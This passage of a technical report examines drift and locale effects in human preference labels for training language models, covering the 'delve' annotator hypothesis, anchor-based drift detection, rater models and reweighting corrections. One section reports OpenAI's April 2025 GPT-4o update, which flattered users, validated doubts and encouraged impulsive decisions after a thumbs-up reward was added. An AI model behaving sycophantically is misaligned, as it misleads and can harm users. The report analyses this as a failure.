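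They then had Llama write many versions of the same abstracts and chose 30 pairs of similar length. One abstract in each pair contained many of the words the second version favoured, and the other contained few. They recruited 400 people through Prolific, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, and asked them which abstract they preferred.

Juzek and Ward excluded nearly half of the participants: 11 who had completed too little, 158 who failed the attention checks and 18 who answered too fast to have read the text. The remaining 213 people made 4,039 choices, and they chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

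Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.10. With β at 0.05, however, the theoretical optimum would multiply the odds of the preferred abstract by almost seven, so even this slight preference could produce noticeable overuse.

The evidence for the preference is weaker than the reported statistics suggest. A simple test gives a p-value below 0.01, but it treats the 4,039 choices as independent, even though each person made up to 20 of them. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. They report a z-score of 33.2, but this compares the average with 0% rather than with the 50% expected by chance. In the same model, the average is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which gives a p-value of about 0.13.

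Even a firm result would not confirm Hern's explanation. The experiment had no comparison group from Britain or the United States, so it can't show that Africans like these words more than anyone else does. It didn't test "delve" either, because Juzek and Ward removed 21 well-known "AI words" in case participants had learned to dislike them. This was a reasonable precaution, since participants chose the wordier style 54.5% of the time when it did not include "nuanced" but only 46.6% when it did. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, also found signs that people react to "delve" differently from other overused words. Juzek and Ward leave open whether age, dialect or the task itself explains the preference. People skimming an unfamiliar abstract may take impressive words as a sign of quality.

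Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, looked for traces of Nigerian English in finished models by comparing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which Meta released some months after Remotasks closed to workers in Nigeria. Chooi measured how similar each model's word pairs were to those in Nigerian and American texts. Training on feedback and instructions moved Llama 2 towards the Nigerian texts and Llama 3.1 slightly away from them. Llama 2 also used fewer contractions, in keeping with the more formal style of Nigerian English.

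Llama 2's apparent shift toward Nigerian English fits the idea that annotators influence a model's style, but there are other explanations. Chooi has no record of Nigerians working on Llama 2 and infers it from Meta's links with Scale. Meta also changed much else between the two models. The Nigerian texts were all written English and may have included different kinds of writing from the American ones, so Llama 2 may have become more formal rather than more Nigerian.

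The figures for "delve" itself don't help the theory:

| Text | Word pairs containing "delve" | Per million |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian English | 5 | 12.5 |
| American English | 22 | 3.1 |
| Llama 2 before this training | 1 | 3.9 |
| Llama 2 after | 7 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.1 before | 2 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 after | 12 | 49.2 |

"Delve" is more common in the Nigerian texts, as Hern wrote. But its use rose sharply in both models, and the model that supposedly had no Nigerian annotators used it more. The counts are too small to be conclusive, as Chooi acknowledges. Human feedback probably contributed to the overuse of such words, but nobody has shown that African annotators were the reason.

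### A new source of feedback at OpenAI

The clearest case of changed feedback altering a widely used model involved feedback from users rather than annotators. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which users soon found excessively agreeable. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

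OpenAI has not published the weights it used, but an example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.62 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering one 0.85 higher. If the main reward has a weight of 80% and users' ratings 20%, the frank answer's combined score is 0.33 higher. Once the weight on users' ratings exceeds about 42%, the flattering answer scores higher, even though neither the main reward's scores nor the users' ratings have changed.

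Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but its standard evaluations looked good. None of those evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update also seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

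OpenAI had added feedback from a different population, its users, who rated whether they liked a single answer instead of choosing the better of two. This was not drift within an annotator pool, and OpenAI does not report that its paid annotators had changed or begun to judge differently. Having the paid annotators repeat old comparisons would not have revealed the problem. The trial with users was also a poor safeguard, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had started to use as a reward.

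## Detecting drift in a stream of labels

The most direct way for developers to find out whether an annotator pool has changed is to repeat a fixed set of comparisons, called anchor comparisons, in batch after batch. The answers being compared stay the same, so a lasting change in the preference rate must come from the annotators, the instructions or the interface.

Stiennon and colleagues' drift check, described earlier, was a looser version because it repeated a type of comparison rather than the same pairs. Labelers compared human-written summaries with summaries from a supervised baseline, a model trained on human-written summaries but not yet on feedback.

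The team reported only that the preference rate stayed relatively constant, "within noise". We can't tell exactly how much drift the noise might have hidden, but their training data allows a rough estimate. It includes 12,779 comparisons between human-written summaries and the second version of the baseline, but only 438 with the third. If labelers preferred the human summaries 65% of the time, comparing two batches of 438 would probably have revealed only a fall of 9 percentage points or more. Rates for different versions of the baseline also aren't comparable, because a better baseline would win more often even if the labelers hadn't changed.

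### What anchors can miss

Anchors can reveal drift only in the preferences they test. Comparisons of Reddit post summaries, for example, would not reveal that annotators had become more cautious about medical advice. A steady rate can also hide opposite changes, if half the pool moves towards an answer and the other half moves away.

Annotators may recognise a repeated pair and give their old answer from memory, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Annotators who discuss difficult comparisons, as Stiennon and colleagues' labelers did, could also settle on an agreed answer to a pair that recurs often. Repeating a type of comparison instead of an exact pair avoids this, but the rate then also varies with the summaries in each batch. A developer who wants exact repeats can keep a large bank of anchors, rarely show the same person the same anchor, and swap the order of the answers.

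Old anchors become harder to disguise as models improve. An annotator who sees a clumsy answer from a two-year-old model among much better ones may guess that it is a test and take extra care. The developer will eventually have to replace these anchors, and should run the old and new sets together for at least one batch. Otherwise a change in the annotators during the switch would look like a difference between the two sets.

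### How many labels a check needs

To compare two batches, the number of independent anchor labels needed in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two preference rates. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real change from p₁ to p₂, at 80%. For a fall from 65% to 60%, n = 7.85 × (0.2275 + 0.24) / 0.0025, or about 1,470 labels per batch.

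Labels from the same annotator are not independent. If each annotator supplies m labels and any two labels from the same annotator have correlation ρ, the developer must multiply the sample size n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 50 labels per annotator and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45.

| Fall to detect | Independent labels per batch | With 50 labels per annotator, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
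| 65% to 63% | 9,040 | 31,200 |
| 65% to 60% | 1,470 | 5,070 |
| 65% to 53% | 260 | 900 |

Meta's first batch for Llama 2 had 5,561 comparisons, so checking it for a five-point fall could have taken almost the whole batch. Spreading the work across more annotators would reduce the number of labels needed, to 2,130 at 10 labels per annotator. If each batch had fewer than about 74 annotators, no number of labels would be enough to detect the fall.

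These figures assume different annotators in each batch. If the same people label both batches, their lasting tastes cancel out and about 1,400 labels per batch are enough. But that comparison can reveal only criteria drift, because it leaves out everyone who joined or left.

Detecting drift takes more labels when an anchor has an obvious winner. If drift adds 0.2 to the reward gap between two answers, a 50% preference becomes 55%, which takes about 1,570 labels per batch to detect, but a 90% preference becomes only 91.7%, which takes about 4,730. So if annotators get used to better models and start to find an old baseline's faults glaring, the anchors will become less sensitive to further drift.

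### Watching a run of batches

Testing every batch separately soon produces false alarms. If a developer tested 14 batches against a known starting rate, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 51%. A control chart instead accumulates evidence from batch to batch. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart for detecting a fall works as follows:

1. Set the expected rate and the smallest fall worth detecting. Here they are 65% and 5 points.
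2. Set an allowance of half that fall, 2.5 points, so that small dips don't add up.
3. After each batch, calculate S = max(0, previous S + 65 − new rate − 2.5), starting from S = 0.
4. Raise an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, h.

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart tracks an average rate that gives older batches progressively less weight. With a weight of 0.3 on the latest batch, the new average is 0.3 × new rate + 0.7 × previous average. The table shows both charts applied to eight batches of 200 independent anchor labels each.

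| Batch | Preference rate | CUSUM (S) | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 0 | 65.3% |
| 2 | 63% | 0 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 66% | 0 | 65.0% |
| 4 | 61% | 1.5 | 63.8% |
| 5 | 60% | 4.0 | 62.7% |
| 6 | 62% | 4.5 | 62.5% |
| 7 | 59% | 8.0 | 61.4% |
| 8 | 60% | 10.5 | 61.0% |

No batch is significantly below 65% by itself, since the standard error is 3.4 points. But the CUSUM chart gives an alarm at batch 7 if h is 6, and at batch 8 if h is 10. The EWMA chart, with the usual limit of three standard errors, would give an alarm only if its moving average fell below 60.7%. A developer who also wants to detect rises needs a second CUSUM in the other direction.

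A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer wait. A standard approximation gives these averages for the CUSUM chart:

| Threshold (h) | Batches between false alarms | Batches needed to detect a fall to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 67 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 170 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 410 | 4.7 |

With weekly batches, the highest threshold would give a false alarm about once in eight years, but it would take nearly five weeks to detect drift, which is most of a six-week labelling contract. The lowest threshold would suit such a contract better. Correlated labels would make false alarms much more frequent. If four new annotators each supplied 50 labels to every batch, with a correlation of 0.05, even the highest threshold would give a false alarm at least about once every 20 batches.

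Repeating an ordinary test after every label is riskier still. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studied AI judges, which can change without notice when their provider releases a new version. Li had the judge repeatedly score a fixed set of anchors that people had already rated. On streams where the judge never changed, a 5% test repeated at every new score gave a false alarm 75% of the time.

Li's alternative works like betting. A gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each new score, bets that the anchors have shifted. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the chance of the money ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, so the developer can check after every score without accumulating false alarms. On one dataset, this method gave false alarms on 3% of unchanged streams and detected a real change of model version 97% of the time. A carefully calibrated CUSUM chart detected that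 change only 8% of the time, because the change was subtle.

Pools of human annotators may be harder to monitor than the judge, which changed all at once and had no memory of the anchors. People change gradually and may remember them. Anchors also made up one in five items, which would be expensive with paid annotators.

Using too few anchors can lead a developer to attribute a change to the wrong cause, which can be worse than missing it. Li also monitored the scores of new answers, and attributed a change to the judge if the anchor scores shifted before those scores did or soon afterwards. Otherwise, Li attributed it to the product that was producing the answers. With 200 anchors and one re-scored every five items, this rule was correct in all 60 runs where only the judge had changed. With 50 anchors and one re-scored every 20 items, it wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48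 of the 60, because the change was detectable in the plentiful ordinary scores long before it was detectable in the anchor scores. Similarly, a developer with few anchors could wrongly attribute a change in the annotators to new material.

### Why agreement statistics miss drift

Agreement statistics can't replace anchors, because they compare annotators' labels with each other's rather than with their own earlier labels. Suppose each annotator follows the pool's shared standard on 90% of comparisons and departs from it at random on the rest. Any two annotators then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If the shared standard shifts from rewarding concise answers to rewarding thorough ones, and annotators follow it as often as before, agreement stays at 82%.

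Kappa can also change when the annotators haven't. Suppose these annotators compare a new model with an old one, and by their shared standard each model gives the better answer half the time. Raw agreement is 82% and chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.64. The new model then improves until it gives the better answer in 90% of comparisons. Each annotator now chooses it 82% of the time, chance agreement rises to 70%, and kappa falls to 0.39, although raw agreement is still 82%.

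For preference labels, the developer can keep chance agreement near 50% by randomising which answer appears on the left and calculating kappa for "left" and "right" instead of "new" and "old". This doesn't work for labels such as "harmful", which can become rare simply because models have improved.

Skewed ratings lowered weighted kappa for the OpenAI summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalysed ratings that 15 of the project's raters gave to summaries of news articles. For factual accuracy, raters agreed exactly 68.5% of the time, but weighted kappa was only 0.50. Most raters gave a large share of 7s, the top score, so much of their agreement counted as chance. Neither statistic shows whether the scores were high because the summaries were good or because the raters failed to distinguish between them.

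### Putting batches on one scale

When annotators give scores instead of choosing between answers, a many-facet Rasch model can separate their severity from the quality of the answers. The version for detecting drift lets severity change over time:

ln[P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = θ − δ − ρ(r, t) − τ(k)

- θ is the quality of the answer.
- δ is how hard it is to score well on this criterion, such as accuracy.
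- ρ(r, t) is the severity of rater r in period t. This is the rater-by-time term.
- τ(k) is how hard it is to move from score k − 1 to score k.

Suppose a scale has only "unacceptable" and "acceptable", δ and τ are 0, and an answer's quality is 1. A rater with severity 0 accepts the answer 73% of the time. If the rater's severity rises to 0.5, the acceptance rate falls to 62%. Without the time term, the model would estimate a single severity of about 0.25 for the rater, which is too high for the early labels and too low for the later ones. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001) applied a Rasch model to this problem in educational testing in *Detecting Differential Rater Functioning over Time (DRIFT)*.

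The model needs a link between batches, such as anchor items rated in both, to distinguish severe raters from poor answers. Suppose raters in batch 1 accept the anchors with average log-odds of 0.8 and the new answers with 1.0. In batch 2 the figures are 0.3 and 1.2. The new answers seem to have improved by only 0.2, but the log-odds for the anchors fell by 0.5 because the raters became more severe, so the real improvement is 0.7. Raters who work on both batches could provide the link instead, but only if their severity hasn't changed.

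Raters' severity can be estimated without having every rater judge every item, as long as shared items link all the raters, directly or through other raters. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* tested this in simulations where raters' initial severities had a standard deviation of 1. The average error in estimated severity was 0.17 when every rater scored every essay and 0.28 when only two scored each one. The model assumes that a rater's severity today is probably close to yesterday's. Without that assumption, the error with two raters per essay was 0.40.

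In the same study, ten people marked 134 essays over four days, and others were told to change their standards deliberately. The model estimated a drift score for each rater, the typical size of the day-to-day change in their severity. Three raters who were told to change scored 0.67, 0.33 and 0.72, while eight of the ten ordinary raters scored 0.17 or less. But one ordinary rater scored 0.37, so a cut-off low enough to catch all three deliberate drifters would also have caught this person. This rater may really have drifted, since nobody knew the true severities.

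*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that a score may also depend on what the rater has just seen. A mediocre answer may look worse after an excellent one. Randomising the order of items helps keep this effect from distorting comparisons between models.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used Rasch models without a time term. After they adjusted for differences between raters, two models trained on human feedback ranked above all the others and above human-written summaries. In the raw ratings, a model called T5 had ranked above both. They call this a proof of concept. They fitted a separate Rasch model to each system's ratings, so the adjusted ranking depends on the assumption that all the scales have the same zero point.

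Preference labels need a different term, because severity towards both answers cancels out. A developer could instead add one for a particular taste:

log-odds of choosing A over B = r(A) − r(B) + b(r, t) × x

Here x is 1 if only A is concise, −1 if only B is, and 0 otherwise, and b(r, t) is annotator r's extra preference for concise answers in period t. The developer can't estimate b unless the anchors include pairs that differ in conciseness. The developer also has to choose in advance which tastes to track, so an unexpected kind of drift could go unnoticed.

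### Annotators whose accuracy changes

Another family of models estimates how often each annotator is right. It began with a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for cases where several people label each item but nobody knows the correct answers:

1. Take the majority label as a provisional answer for each item.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy against the provisional answers.
3. Work out the answers again, giving accurate annotators more weight.
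4. Repeat the previous two steps until the estimates settle.

Suppose one annotator with 90% accuracy chooses A and two with 60% accuracy choose B. If A and B are equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4, so A is correct with 80% probability even though the majority chose B.

The full model also estimates which mistakes each person tends to make. With three possible labels (A, B and a tie), this takes six numbers per annotator, whereas the simplest version needs one. According to *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014), the full model often overfits small datasets. Estimating it separately for each period would make the overfitting worse.

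Later models let workers' accuracy change over time. *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010) tracks these changes without a set of correct answers. *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd* (2019) links label quality to workers' attention and estimates how many tasks suit each worker. *A Light-weight, Effective and Efficient Model for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (2022) updates its estimate of a worker's quality after every task.

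Evidence on whether workers' accuracy changes over time is mixed. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) followed crowdworkers on three kinds of task, such as describing images, and found that their accuracy changed very little. For one of the three, it measured accuracy by agreement with the majority, so it would have missed a change shared by all workers. *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (2024) found that a worker's accuracy on one set of tasks could differ from their overall accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Accuracy on small sets varies a lot by chance, but two workers with over 50,000 labels each also had good and bad spells, with moderately correlated accuracy on neighbouring sets. Runs of easy or hard tasks could produce the same pattern.

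Simple attention checks may not catch such changes. The image labeller described earlier passed eight of ten checks despite a late decline in accuracy, according to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*.

Recent work on language-model feedback has mostly treated annotators' accuracy as fixed. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied a Dawid–Skene model to 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. The model classified 29% of the comparisons as ties, against 12% under simple voting, and the team left ties out of training. They also gave less weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators disagreed. With DPO, these changes raised a Llama model's win rate on a benchmark of difficult prompts from 43.7% to 46.6% but lowered a Qwen model's from 78.2% to 77.1%.

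This method would give a single average reliability score to an annotator whose judgement declined halfway through. A developer could fit the model separately to each period or let the scores change gradually, but the model would still assume that every comparison has a true preference and infer it from the annotators. If nine out of ten annotators changed their standards together, the model would lower the tenth annotator's reliability score.

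*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses a Bradley–Terry formula with a commitment level, c, for each annotator:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(c × (r(A) − r(B)))

A fully committed annotator has c = 1, and someone who labels at random has c = 0. This suggests a way to tell carelessness from a change of taste. If c falls to 0.5, every preference rate moves halfway towards 50%. For example, the share choosing the concise answer falls from 65% to 58% on one anchor and rises from 35% to 42% on another. If annotators have come to like concise answers less, both shares fall, so a developer needs anchors on both sides of 50%.

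Golden questions, which have known answers, can also reveal carelessness. They are less useful for detecting changes in taste, because taste has little effect on how people answer a question with an undisputed answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) cites noise levels above 20% in many preference datasets, so a few wrong answers don't prove that an annotator has changed.

### Finding the cause of a change

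In the opening example of drift, the preference for concise answers fell from 65% to 53%. Suppose that between the two batches the vendor replaced many annotators, the developer released a better model and the guidelines changed. The two original batches can't show which of these mattered, because everything changed at once. The developer has to collect the combinations that are missing:

1. Check that the fall is too large to be chance, allowing for correlated labels. Also check that the developer hasn't changed how it filters labels or counts ties.
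2. Bring back some of the original annotators to judge the old comparisons under the old instructions. A fall beyond the annotators' ordinary inconsistency suggests criteria drift.
3. Give the same comparisons and old instructions to the current pool. The difference from the returning annotators is composition shift.
4. Randomly give some current annotators the new instructions for the old comparisons. The difference from those with the old instructions is the effect of the instructions.
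5. Have the current pool judge the new material under the new instructions. Any remaining difference comes from the material.

The results might look like this:

| Annotators | Instructions | Material | Prefers concise | Change | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pool, at the time | Old | Old | 65% | | |
| Original pool, returning | Old | Old | 63% | −2 | Criteria drift |
| Current pool | Old | Old | 58% | −5 | Composition shift |
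| Current pool | New | Old | 55% | −3 | Instructions |
| Current pool | New | New | 53% | −2 | Material |

The order of the steps can affect the result. If the new guidelines matter only for the kind of answer the new model writes, their effect would appear in this sequence to come from the material. Testing all eight combinations of annotators, instructions and material would reveal this, but would take far more labels. Even the shorter sequence needs thousands of labels per row to measure a two-point change, so a developer with a modest budget can expect to identify only the largest cause.

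Annotators who have worked under the new guidelines for months may keep applying them after receiving the old ones, so new recruits are better for testing the instructions. Returning annotators may also be unrepresentative, because the people who left for good could have drifted more. The developer should collect all the new labels over the same few weeks, with old and new material in random order. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* notes that, with random order, drift raises or lowers every group of items alike, so it affects comparisons between groups less.

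After the third step, two explanations remain possible. The current annotators may have different tastes, or they may read the old instructions differently. To distinguish these, the developer can add comparisons that the instructions settle. For example, if the instructions put accuracy above style, one answer could be dull but correct and the other lively but wrong. If the current annotators choose the lively answer more often than the returning ones, they probably read the task differently. If both groups choose the correct answer but disagree on comparisons the instructions don't settle, they probably have different tastes.

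None of this is possible unless the developer kept the right records from the start:

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| A lasting identifier for each annotator, across vendors | Distinguishing new people from people with new standards |
| Each annotator's vendor, country of residence and working language | Measuring changes in the mix of annotators |
| The exact instructions and a copy of the interface | Repeating the old task |
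| The full text of each prompt and both answers, the order shown and the model version | Reusing old comparisons as anchors |
| The time of each label and how long it took | Finding fatigue, jumps between sessions and rushed work |
| Every individual label, including ties and discarded ones | Ruling out a change in filtering or aggregation |

Many public preference datasets lack even annotator identifiers. Huang and colleagues also used one such dataset, HelpSteer2, and treated each position in its lists of labels as a separate annotator. Their method still improved the results, but position 3 may be a different annotator in every comparison, so nobody could use the positions to tell whether a person had drifted.

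## Correcting for drift and locale

Once developers know why labels have changed, they have to decide whose judgments the labels should represent, and by which standards, before choosing a correction. Returning the preference rate to its old value is right only if the old labels represented the right people, judging by standards those people still hold.

### Whom the labels should represent

Labels could represent the preferences of the guideline writers, the model's present users or a wider public. In the second batch of the running example, group X prefers the concise answer 65% of the time and group Y 45%, for an overall rate of 53%. Suppose X makes up 30% of the model's users but 80% of the public, and the guideline writers choose the concise answer 75% of the time when they label a sample themselves.

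| Labels should represent | Right preference rate | Reward gap | Suitable correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines' authors | 75% | 1.10 | Retrain the annotators and relabel doubtful comparisons |
| Present users | 51% | 0.04 | Reweight the labels to match the users |
| Wider public | 61% | 0.45 | Reweight the labels to match the public |

The uncorrected batch is close to what users want, but its reward gap of 0.12 is much too small for the other two targets.

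If the labels are meant to reflect the judgment of the people who wrote the guidelines, annotators' own tastes are a source of error, and their nationality doesn't matter as long as they follow the guidelines. This approach suits a fixed safety rule, and Stiennon and colleagues also used it for summaries.

Matching present users makes more sense for tone or length, but it can reinforce an imbalance between groups. If answers that suit group X drive away members of group Y, Y's share of users falls, and the next set of weights gives Y less say. A public target avoids this, but somebody has to decide which public, and many of its members may never use the model. A developer can also mix targets, for example using the authors' standard for dangerous requests and the users' for holiday plans.

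### Which changes to follow

If the target is users or the public, the labels should reflect a real change in their preferences, even though that change counts as criteria drift. In the running example, the right rate for the public is 61% if people in X have come to like concise answers less, but it may still be 65% if X's annotators were only tired.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for ways to distinguish changes in people's moral preferences from noise. Their 404 participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. The patients differed in eight respects, such as their time on the waiting list and how many children depended on them. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on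 the comparison. They were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient.

The team also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session. Over time, some people relied on fewer of the eight features. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a developer should learn from their later choices, or they may have grown tired and stopped reading the rest, in which case the earlier choices are better. The choices look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

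A study of choices about who should get a kidney suggests giving recent labels more weight when people have changed their minds, and using training methods that tolerate noise when the changes are random. Choosing the right correction matters most for the least stable participants. Models trained on their individual choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than models of the most stable participants. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict random choices. The study lasted days rather than months, and choosing who gets a kidney is very different from choosing between two chatbot answers, so preference labels for chatbots may be more or less stable.

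### Reweighting the groups

Post-stratification means reweighting labels so that each group counts in proportion to its share of a chosen population:

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the labels

To match a public that is 80% X and 20% Y, the developer weights the training loss for each X label in the second batch by 0.8/0.4 = 2 and for each Y label by 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. The preference rate becomes 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 45% = 61%, and the reward gap rises from 0.12 to 0.45.

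This is still 4 points below the first batch, because X's own rate fell by 5 points and X has 80% of the weight. Reweighting can't remove those 4 points, whether they come from a change of mind, fatigue or new instructions.

It also costs precision. The number of equally weighted labels that would carry as much information is roughly:

effective number = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

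If the batch has 1,000 labels, then 400 have a weight of 2 and 600 have a weight of 1/3. The effective number of labels is 1,000² / 1,667 = 600, so the developer has in effect lost 400 labels.

The loss grows quickly when an important group is scarce. If X had supplied only 5% of the labels, each of its labels would need a weight of 16, and the 1,000 labels would be worth about 78 equally weighted ones. Capping the weights at 4 would raise this to 190, but X would then have only half the total weight, and the estimated rate would be 55% instead of 61%. If X had supplied no labels, reweighting would be impossible.

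Post-stratification also assumes that the annotators in a group judge like the rest of that group. Giving Kenyan graduates more weight does not make them judge like Kenyans who left school at 16. Labels from people in Kenya that are recorded as Canadian get Canadian weights. If a translated instruction misled a whole group, reweighting could increase the error.

Smaller groups make the assumption more plausible, but leave too few labels in each group. Twelve countries, four age bands and two genders make 96 groups, or about ten labels per group in a batch of 1,000. Survey researchers handle this with a multilevel model, similar to the one Saakyan and colleagues used, that estimates each small group's rate partly from similar groups. They then weight the estimates by each group's share of the population. Drawing on similar groups reduces the noise, but it also makes an unusual group look more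 ordinary than it is.

### Linking pools with shared comparisons

When the recorded annotator groups don't explain the change, the developer can have the new pool relabel a random sample of the old comparisons. The relabeled comparisons work like anchors, but because they are used to convert one pool's labels to the other's scale, the sample has to cover every kind of comparison in the dataset.

Suppose the old pool chose the concise answer in 65% of this overlap set and the new pool, under the same instructions, chooses it in 58%. The log-odds are 0.62 and 0.32, so the new pool's are 0.30 lower. To put the second batch on the old pool's scale, the developer adds 0.30 to its log-odds of 0.12, which raises its share of concise choices from 53% to 60%. This correction assumes that the old pool is closer to the target, which the overlap set can't show. If the new pool is closer, the developer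 should subtract 0.30 from the old labels' log-odds instead.

Nobody can add 0.30 to a single label, which is only a choice between A and B. In practice, the developer would add a term to the reward model's formula:

log-odds of choosing A over B = r(A) − r(B) + c × z × x

Here z is 1 for labels from the new pool and 0 for the rest, and x marks which answer is concise, as in the earlier formula for annotators' tastes. Training on both pools would put c near −0.30, and the rewards r would then reflect the old pool's preferences.

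With 1,000 independent labels from each pool, the 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.30 would run from about 0.12 to 0.48. With 200 from each, the interval would include zero, so a small overlap set could easily lead to a correction for a difference that doesn't exist.

The method also assumes that the pools differ by the same amount on every subject. If the new pool dislikes brevity only in medical answers, a single adjustment will be too small for those and too large for everything else. A developer who can relabel only a few comparisons could choose the ones on which reward models trained on the two pools disagree most. This would replace some of the most doubtful labels, but the sample would exaggerate the average difference between the pools.

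### Collecting labels locally

If a model has users in a place that none of its annotators come from, the developer needs new labels. Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected such labels for Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture in *CARE*. Native speakers rated about 31,700 answers to 3,490 questions for how well they fitted the culture's expectations. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-rated answers to each question and trained four small language models on the pairs with DPO. GPT-4o scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 by comparing them with human reference answers, and its scores correlated at 0.93 with those of native annotators.

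| Model | Chinese, before and after | Arabic, before and after | Japanese, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49, 6.89 | 5.33, 5.84 | 5.09, 5.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.28, 7.61 | 4.61, 5.06 | 3.78, 3.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78, 4.88 | 3.30, 3.86 | 2.63, 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53, 3.61 | 2.11, 2.38 | 2.34, 2.35 |

The largest gain was 29%, for Llama in Chinese, while Mistral barely improved in Chinese or Japanese. Guo and colleagues conclude that a model needs some basic knowledge of a culture before preference labels can help. Llama's results in Japanese support this. A version with extra training on Japanese text scored 5.69, compared with 2.63 for the ordinary version. Local preference labels then added much less, raising the score to 6.01.

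In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and language, training on these labels beat training on any general preference dataset the team tried, some of which were 3 to 17 times larger. But the general datasets did not focus on culture, so the advantage may have come from the questions rather than the annotators. The team could have separated the two by asking people from elsewhere to rate the same answers.

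Only two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators produced the main ratings. When nine others rated a sample, agreement was very high (0.84–0.92 on Krippendorff's alpha), possibly because many questions test knowledge, for example of proverbs. Two Arab annotators can't represent the disagreements over religion that Altinisik and colleagues found among Arabic speakers. A pool this small would also be very vulnerable to composition shift, since replacing one of the two Arab annotators could change half of the Arabic labels.

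Local annotators can work on foreign subjects as well as local ones. In another experiment with equal amounts of data, Llama did best on Chinese and Arab culture after training on a mixture of local and foreign questions. Training on foreign questions alone lowered its scores.

### Discounting old labels

If people's preferences really have changed, a developer can give recent labels more weight without discarding the old ones. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt DPO to do this. Their method, non-stationary DPO, uses this loss:

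loss = −sum over labels of γ^(T − t − 1) × ln sigmoid(h)

- T is the present time step and t is the step in which the annotator gave the label. The newest labels have t = T − 1 and a weight of 1.
- γ is the discount factor per time step, between 0 and 1.
- h is the reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers, which DPO calculates from the language model's own probabilities.

When γ is 0.95, a label's weight halves about every 13.5 steps (ln 0.5 / ln 0.95). If every step has the same number of labels, 100 weighted steps are equivalent to about 39 unweighted ones.

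The length of a step matters as much as γ. In an earlier example, annotators preferred the concise answer 65%, 60%, 50% and 45% of the time in four rounds, an average of 55%. Discounting each round with γ = 0.95 gives 54.6%, which barely corrects for the drift, while γ = 0.5 gives 49.7%.

For a simplified class of models, Son and colleagues derive a value for γ:

γ = 1 − √(B / (d × T))

B is an upper limit on the total drift, and d is the number of features on which the reward depends. With 100 steps and B/d at 0.25, the discount factor γ is 0.95, and more drift requires a faster discount. In practice, nobody knows B in advance. When the theory allows for drift, the guaranteed limit on the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels. Halving that limit therefore takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times as many under standard results for fixed preferences.

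Son and colleagues tested the method on simulated drift. In one experiment, the labels followed American survey opinions for the first third of 100 steps, moved gradually to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil, and stayed there for the last third. They kept only answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points. A Llama 2 model trained with the discount predicted the final country's preferences with over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for one trained with ordinary DPO.

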